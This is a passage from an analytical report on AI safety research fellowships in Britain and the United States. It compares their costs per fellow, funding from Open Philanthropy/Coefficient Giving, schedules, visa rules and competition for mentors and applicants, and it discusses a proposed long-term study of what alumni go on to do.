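The 2023 grant may once have been larger. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's page on the *Existential Risk Alliance*, ERA had received about $1.75 million from Open Philanthropy by December 2023, but the two grants above total about $1.33 million. Open Philanthropy changed the amount on its page for the 2023 grant in April 2025, so it may have reduced the grant after ERA spent less than expected. A third grant could also explain the gap. If ERA spent all the extra money on the 2023 round, each place cost about £32,000.

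Similarly, Open Philanthropy's *Existential Risk Alliance Cambridge AI Fellowship* originally gave the amount of the next grant, for 2024, as £809,000. The later text, which Longterm Wiki's *Existential Risk Alliance* reproduces, gives £611,738, about a quarter less. Estimates of the cost per place based on announcements made before the program ran may therefore be too high. The 2025 grant is hard to convert into a cost per place because Longterm Wiki describes it as paying for two fellowships and a conference on technical AI governance.

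LASR Labs' costs are the hardest to work out. Open Philanthropy's *LASR Labs Fellowship Program* records a grant of £230,010. If this paid for one cohort of 12 to 16, it came to between £14,400 and £19,200 per person, which is £3,400 to £8,200 more than the £11,000 stipend. In October 2024 Arcadia Impact, which runs LASR Labs, received £1,256,600 for an office, effective altruism groups in London and AI safety projects including LASR Labs, according to Longterm Wiki's *Arcadia Impact*. The grant description doesn't give the fellowship's share.

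Staff costs account for much of the difference between a stipend and the full cost of a place. In 2025, ERA advertised research manager jobs at £62,000 to £75,000 a year, well below GovAI's rate. At those salaries, ten weeks of a manager's time would cost £2,400 to £3,600 per fellow, before employer's taxes. ERA's website also lists 11 people who run its programs and office.

The most important figure for a funder is the cost of each additional person in the field, which depends on how much the fellowship raises a person's chance of entering it. Nobody has measured that effect. If it is 20 percentage points, five places at £21,300 each produce one extra person, for about £107,000. At ten points the cost is £213,000, and it doubles again if half of those people take jobs that someone equally good would have filled. Even £213,000 might be reasonable for a whole career in AI safety. Dividing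 the cost of a place by ERA's 80 percent gives only about £27,000 per alumnus doing relevant work, but that includes alumni who would have entered the field anyway.

### Relying on one funder

CHERI began with money from the Long-Term Future Fund, an effective altruism grantmaker. The fund considered the grant risky because nobody had run the program before and the organizers still needed to find more mentors. It was also unclear how many promising students in Switzerland would otherwise go to a similar program abroad. Open Philanthropy was supporting CHERI by May 2023 and has since made large grants to all three programs.

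If Coefficient Giving concluded that AI safety has enough junior researchers and too few managers, as Żurek's review of the field suggests it might, ERA, Pivotal and LASR Labs could all lose most of their funding within a year or so. They would then be looking for new donors at the same time. Programs funded a year or two at a time also can't easily promise research managers permanent jobs.

A dominant funder can also influence what a program studies. Open Philanthropy's description of its 2023 grant mentions existential risks in general, while the 2024 description specifies risks from advanced AI. ERA dropped its other subjects that year. The grant descriptions don't show whether ERA made that decision before asking for the money or made it knowing what the funder preferred.

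Coefficient Giving also employs some of the people whose training it funded. ERA and LASR Labs both list it among their alumni's employers. When it decides whether a program works, it may therefore be relying partly on staff who have good memories of that program. Hiring them is not improper in a small field, and former fellows probably understand the programs better than most grantmakers do.

Having one main funder may also help explain why so little evidence is public. Kidd says that Coefficient Giving has investigated MATS's impact in detail several times without publishing the results, and expects that it has done the same for its other large grantees. If so, ERA and Pivotal may already have satisfied the only funder that can renew their grants. AI Safety Camp, which has never had a grant from a major funder, was the only program in Thomas-Walters's audit to commission an outside assessment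 and publish it in full. Kidd says it did so because it had trouble raising money, a reason that richer programs lacked.

Outsiders could learn more if Coefficient Giving published its analyses, even with sensitive details removed. It has said it is considering a project to set clearer standards for how grantees track their results. It could also require a shared near-miss study as a condition of its grants. No single program has enough applicants near the admission cutoff to do the study alone, and Coefficient Giving is the only organization with strong influence over all three programs.

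## How the European programs fit with those in the United States

Someone who applies to ERA, Pivotal or LASR Labs will probably also look at three American programs. MATS, in Berkeley, California, is the largest. The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI) runs a summer fellowship next to Harvard, in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The AI company Anthropic pays outside researchers to spend four months on safety questions that match its own priorities. MATS and Anthropic also have places in London, so they also compete with the European programs for people who don't plan to leave Britain.

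| | MATS | CBAI | Anthropic Fellows Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round | Winter 2027 | Summer 2026 | May and July 2026 |
| Length | 12 weeks | 9 weeks | 4 months |
| Fellows | 120 in summer 2026 | 30 | Over 200 since early 2025 |
| Stipend | $19,200 | $10,000 | $3,850 or £2,310 a week |
| Housing | Free | Free for people from elsewhere | Not stated |
| Computing | Up to $16,000 a month | Up to $10,000 in total | About $15,000 a month |
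| Subjects | Seven tracks, including policy and biosecurity | Technical safety, governance, technical governance, economics of AI | Mainly experiments on AI models |
| Place | Berkeley or London | Cambridge, Massachusetts | Berkeley, London or remote |
| Visa help | For the US only | None | None |

MATS had its largest round yet in summer 2026, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*. Its pay is rising quickly, from $15,000 for 12 weeks that summer ($1,250 a week) to $1,600 a week now. At $1.30 to the pound, the new rate is about £1,230 a week, compared with £1,000 at ERA, and MATS fellows don't pay rent.

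CBAI is much closer in scale to the European programs. Its summer fellowship has 30 fellows, according to AI Safety Tracker's *CBAI Summer Research Fellowship 2026*. CBAI also ran a spring round for up to 15 people. It planned to double its cohort in 2026 and quadruple its staff, according to its job advertisement *Research Program Associate, AI Safety*. *CBAI Summer Research Fellowship in AI Safety 2026 (Fully-funded)* (Ogar, 2026) lists one to two hours of mentoring a week and an extension of up to six months.

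Anthropic pays by far the most. Its British rate for the May and July 2026 cohorts comes to nearly £40,000 over four months, while LASR Labs paid £11,000 for 13 weeks that summer. Anthropic reports that over 65 percent of its fellows have published work from the fellowship and that over 35 percent of past fellows joined the company full time. If that share holds for all 200 fellows, about 70 have joined. The program is therefore partly a way to hire, although it doesn't guarantee an offer.

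These results looked slightly better when the programs were smaller. For the May and July cohorts, Anthropic advertised that over 80 percent of earlier fellows had produced papers and over 40 percent had received full-time offers. Some recent fellows may not have published yet, and not everyone accepts an offer. The share of MATS alumni working in AI safety has fallen from about 80 percent to 75 percent. Lack of time since the program is a less likely explanation there, because MATS counts only people who took part before 2026. The drop is small, but it is a reason not to assume that a program can double in size and keep its old success rate.

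### What became of the Stanford fellowship

The Stanford summer fellowship, which the first European programs partly copied, still exists, but few Europeans are eligible. By 2025 SERI described it as "currently only open to Stanford students," and the 2026 round had the same restriction. That round paid $8,000 for ten weeks, $500 more than in 2022, and required fellows to work full time on campus and finish with a poster and a presentation. The fellowship never narrowed to AI, and Stanford still invited projects on nuclear war, pandemics and climate change.

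The Stanford initiative has had more influence through MATS than through its summer fellowship. It started MATS, originally called SERI MATS (the first S stood for Stanford), with the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that supports such projects. Open Philanthropy made three grants totaling $195,000 for what was then a two-month program for students. According to Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, it had already given $210,000 in May 2021 for the summer fellowship's stipends, enough for 28 people at the 2022 rate. MATS now has 631 alumni and has long been larger than the fellowship.

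### Taking one program after another

A European fellowship can be a first step toward an American one. Pivotal lists Anthropic's fellowship among the places its alumni have gone, though it doesn't say how many went there. Anthropic cares more about whether applicants can carry out research than about their credentials, and a finished Pivotal project is good evidence that they can.

Fellows have less reason to go from MATS to a European fellowship, because MATS pays more and about 80 percent of those who apply for its extension get another 6 to 12 months. An engineer who wanted to switch to policy might still choose GovAI next. Otherwise, the people who move toward Europe have mostly finished training. MATS lists Apollo Research and Timaeus among the organizations its alumni helped found. Apollo Research now supplies mentors to Pivotal and LASR Labs, and Timaeus has taken on Pivotal alumni.

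When people take several fellowships in a row, fewer places are left for newcomers. A fifth of the ERA alumni in Clay's data did another fellowship afterwards. At that rate, 100 people fill at least 120 places, so the number of newcomers grows more slowly than the number of places. A second fellowship is worthwhile if it teaches something the first couldn't, but it is a waste if people take it because they can't find a job.

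Whether a particular sequence is possible depends on the calendar.

| Program | January–May 2026 | June–December 2026 | Early 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | January 5–March 27 | June–August; September 28–December 4 | January 19–April 10 |
| CBAI | February 2–April 10 | June 8–August 10 | – |
| Anthropic | From May | From July 20 | From January |
| ERA | From February | July 6–September 11 | January 18–March 26 |
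| Pivotal | February–April | June 29–August 28 | From January 18, 15 weeks or more |
| LASR Labs | Winter round | July 20–October 16 | January 11–April 9 |
| GovAI | – | June 8–August 28 | January 18–April 9 |

The summer rounds all overlapped, so an applicant could take only one. MATS's ten-week autumn round began after most of them had ended, 17 days after ERA's and a month after Pivotal's. LASR Labs's round overlapped with it by nearly three weeks, and Anthropic's four-month July cohort by more than seven.

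The application deadlines made a European summer program much less useful for getting into MATS that autumn than it might seem. MATS closed its autumn applications on June 7, the day before CBAI and GovAI started their summer rounds and three weeks before Pivotal did. Anyone going straight from a European summer program to MATS therefore had to apply before doing any of the research that was supposed to make them a stronger candidate.

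Waiting for the January MATS program works better. Suppose the software engineer with the idea about safety tests spent the summer at Pivotal. The project ended on August 28 and MATS accepted applications until September 6, so the engineer had nine days to add a finished report to the application. If MATS made an offer in November, the engineer would start on January 19, almost five months after leaving Pivotal. A Pivotal extension could fund most of that gap.

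ERA's summer fellows finished five days after the MATS deadline, so they would have had to apply with a draft. They had over a month before Anthropic's deadline of October 18. LASR Labs teams finished only two days before that deadline, but a team that has already submitted its paper doesn't need much longer to apply.

In early 2027 the programs' dates overlap almost completely. LASR Labs starts on January 11, ERA, Pivotal and GovAI on January 18, and MATS on January 19. Anthropic's next cohort also begins in January. Applicants may have to decide before they know all their options, because GovAI promised decisions in October and MATS in early to mid-November. Reuben writes that ERA sends offers as soon as it finds suitable people. If a fellow accepts a place at ERA in October and leaves for MATS in November, ERA has two months to fill the place and rearrange the mentoring.

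The next MATS summer round runs from June 1 to August 20, 2027, after all the European winter rounds should have ended. Applications open on December 17. The deadline for summer 2026 was January 18, according to *MATS Summer 2026 Fellow*, a listing for the program. If MATS keeps to that date, ERA, Pivotal and GovAI fellows will have to apply by the first day of their winter rounds.

Programs could fix some of this with little effort. MATS could let applicants in the middle of another fellowship send a short update on their research before mentors choose. Starting some of the winter rounds in February or March would also help, though awkward for students who need to be back at university by a certain date.

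### Governance, visas and governments

European programs offer a larger share of their places in governance than programs in the United States do. ERA's two governance tracks made up 71 percent of its summer 2026 cohort, and all of GovAI's research fellows work on governance. LASR Labs, however, has no governance projects.

Policy and governance is one of seven tracks at MATS, and the Anthropic Fellows Program began with technical research. But MATS is so large that 17 governance fellows, or 14 percent of its summer 2026 cohort, would have been enough to match ERA's two governance tracks combined. Europe's advantage in governance may therefore lie more in the share of fellows who work on it than in the number of places.

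The American programs are also adding subjects. CBAI has a track on the economics of advanced AI, covering growth, jobs and market concentration. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today* (2026), a university careers notice, lists an Anthropic track on economics and policy. For winter 2027, MATS encourages applications from policy professionals with backgrounds in US-China relations, biosecurity or nuclear policy. A specialist who would have been a nuclear fellow at ERA in 2023 could now apply to MATS, though the project would have to concern AI.

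A governance fellow also has to consider which government they want to influence. Some of CBAI's first fellows presented their reports to policymakers in Washington. GovAI fellows on the applied track can work on a project that UK AISI submitted. Knowing how one government works is only partly useful when dealing with another, so the European and American programs complement each other better in governance than in interpretability, which is the same in the UK and the US.

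Being in Europe matters less for access to UK AISI's researchers. MATS had mentors from the institute in summer 2026, and CBAI's *Apply Now* named it for the spring round in Massachusetts. A fellow in London can still meet these researchers over lunch and get to know their colleagues, which can help in a job search.

The European programs have weaker ties to EU institutions. Some LASR Labs alumni work at the office that enforces the AI Act, and an ERA fellow worked on the EU's code of practice in summer 2026. But all the main European programs are in Britain, which left the EU in 2020. A program in Brussels would strengthen these ties more than another one in London.

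Visas are a stronger reason to have programs on both sides of the Atlantic. CBAI takes international students whose studies already give them permission to work in the United States, but it can't sponsor anyone else. Anthropic requires fellows to have the right to work in the United States, Britain or Canada. MATS arranges J-1 exchange visas for Berkeley. ERA, LASR Labs and GovAI help with British visas.

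A British graduate can therefore join MATS in Berkeley or work from Anthropic's London office, but probably can't go to CBAI. A French graduate without the right to work in Britain also loses the Anthropic option. An Indian graduate in the same position can realistically choose between MATS in Berkeley and the European programs. MATS says it can probably offer a place in London to someone who can't get a US visa, but it provides no visa support there. The London place therefore helps the British graduate, who needs no visa there, much more than the Indian one.

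GovAI warns that people who need a three-month work visa for its program must stay for some time in the country where they apply. Someone finishing another fellowship abroad may need to go home to apply, which makes the short gaps between programs even shorter.

### MATS in London

MATS helped to build LISA, the office that two of the three main European programs now use. MATS's leadership co-founded LISA in September 2023, according to the MATS staff profile *Lisa Thiergart*. LISA's announcement lists Ryan Kidd and Christian Smith, who now run MATS, on the founding team. LISA's advisers included Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research and Callum McDougall of ARENA.

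Henry Sleight writes in a testimonial that an early MATS extension "would not have been possible" without LISA's office. MATS had only one team member in London at the time. Pivotal moved into the building the following year, when the office was already full of AI safety researchers.

The programs share advisers as well as a building. MATS's page *Ryan Kidd* lists him as a board member of LISA and an adviser to Pivotal. It also lists Catalyze Impact, which a Pivotal alumnus helped to found. It would be odd for Kidd, who heads MATS, to advise Pivotal if the people running the two programs saw each other mainly as rivals. But people in a small field with so many shared advisers may also be slow to notice when its programs are too similar.

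Open Philanthropy pays for much of this shared infrastructure. Good Ventures' *London Initiative for Safe AI* records a grant of £1,268,000 to LISA in March 2025, about twice what ERA received for its whole 2024 program. One shared office is almost certainly cheaper than several separate ones, but Pivotal and LASR Labs would both have to move if LISA closed.

### Whether the programs compete for mentors

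The case against adding more programs is that they all compete for the same mentors' time. UK AISI and Google DeepMind have supplied mentors to programs in both Europe and the United States, and ERA and the Center on Long-Term Risk have both found mentors scarce. If a researcher can advise only one fellow this winter and chooses a MATS fellow over an ERA fellow, the field gains nothing from having both programs.

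The clash in January makes this worse, because a mentor with one free hour a week gets requests from five programs for roughly the same three months, then few or none for May.

But the supply of mentors has grown a lot. MATS had 15 mentors for 60 participants in summer 2023, or four participants per mentor. By summer 2026 it had 100 mentors for 120 participants, or 1.2 per mentor. Some mentors share participants, so each mentor's workload has fallen by less than these ratios imply. Even so, a program running out of mentors would probably give each of them more participants.

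MATS also turns mentors away. According to Kidd, it accepted everyone who offered to mentor in summer 2022, but only 27 percent for winter 2026. Many of those it rejected may have been too inexperienced or had projects that MATS thought weak. But if even a few were good, ERA and Pivotal could use them, and MATS could ask rejected applicants whether it may pass on their names.

Experienced mentors are harder to replace. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability, has mentored about 60 people at MATS, as many as two cohorts at ERA. A program can't produce another mentor like that in a year, but it can make better use of such mentors' time. In one biosecurity stream described in MATS's *Autumn 2026*, fellows also get roughly weekly help from a postdoctoral researcher or PhD student in the mentor's group. This adds supervision without taking experienced mentors' time from other programs, and it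 gives the junior researcher practice at mentoring.

The programs could find out fairly easily how much mentoring they take from each other. Each could ask its mentors whether they would have mentored for another program if it hadn't invited them. If most say yes, a new program mainly moves mentoring around; otherwise, it adds some.

### Applicants and money

Applicants seem plentiful, which is the best argument for having more programs. MATS rejected 2,077 people in summer 2026. If only one in 20 of them would have done as well as the fellows it accepted, those 104 people could fill three ERA cohorts. MATS says it looks for people whom traditional routes overlook, and a second program with different mentors will overlook different people than MATS does.

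The programs compete for the applicants they all want. Pivotal pays $1,000 to anyone who recommends someone it accepts, even though it rejects 97 percent of applicants. CBAI offered a $100 gift card for the same kind of referral. These payments suggest that both programs consider it hard to find the right people, even with hundreds of applications.

A strong programmer with the right to work in Britain would earn £13,100 more from ten weeks at Anthropic than from ten weeks at ERA. If ERA and LASR Labs compete for such people, they will often lose, and they would make little difference when they won, because those people already had a good alternative. The programs have more to offer a lawyer, a student who needs a visa, or someone whose research question doesn't match any company's priorities.

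Some of the programs are relaxed about competing for applicants. LASR Labs tells applicants that MATS, Pivotal, ERA and PIBBSS, a program that brings researchers from other disciplines into AI safety, are all excellent opportunities. It recommends its own program to people who like working in teams and want to write an academic paper. A program with far more applicants than places loses little by sending people elsewhere, but the advice still helps applicants choose.

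It is harder to judge whether the programs compete for money. Coefficient Giving has supported MATS, LISA and all three main European programs, so a grant to one could in principle leave less for another. Anthropic pays for its own fellows, which adds to the total. Funding has also been growing. LISA advertised a talk by Kidd in May 2026 about what stops people from spending the field's money well, and claimed that money was surging in from foundations and investors. An event listing is weak evidence, but it suggests that the programs were not short of money.

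The European and US programs seem to complement each other more than they compete, mainly because of visas and governance. The case for this is weakest for technical projects in London, where MATS, Anthropic, Pivotal and LASR Labs all offer them, partly with mentors from the same few employers. A fifth program of that kind would probably take more from the others than it added.

### Kidd's proposal for a long-term study

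Kidd has suggested replacing some of this guesswork with a study that follows people from several training programs, including ERA and PIBBSS, and compares what they do over time. Kidd made the suggestion during an argument about whether MATS had become better or worse at choosing people, and compared MATS with SPAR, a remote, part-time program without stipends that had just accepted about 300 people, three times as many as MATS. Kidd was willing to bet that the average SPAR participant's research had much less impact than the average MATS participant's, but admitted there might be many confounders.

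A simple comparison of results would favor MATS, since it can choose from thousands of applicants and pays its fellows to work full time. A fairer study would focus on people who applied to the same two programs in the same season and got into one or both. The overlapping winter rounds of 2027 would suit such a study, because many people must have applied to both MATS and ERA within the same week in September. The study would also need a rule for people who attend two programs, or the European programs could look better because some of their participants went on to American ones.

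Deciding what to count is harder. Kidd's evidence that MATS had improved included mentors' ratings, jobs and scores on coding tests. The critic in that argument thought these mostly measured skill at machine learning, and claimed that half of recent participants couldn't explain why AI might be an existential risk. Kidd disagreed. A study that counted technical jobs and citations would favor MATS and Anthropic, and could easily miss a GovAI fellow who helped write one good regulation.

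The critic offered to bet on how things would look in five years, with a small panel of trusted outsiders as judges. A study could use a similar panel to read short accounts of what alumni had done, with the program's name removed, and rate how much each person had contributed to reducing the risk. The panelists would disagree and would recognize some of the alumni, but they could give credit for a regulation as well as a paper. The programs would also have to agree on what they were trying to achieve before anyone saw the results.
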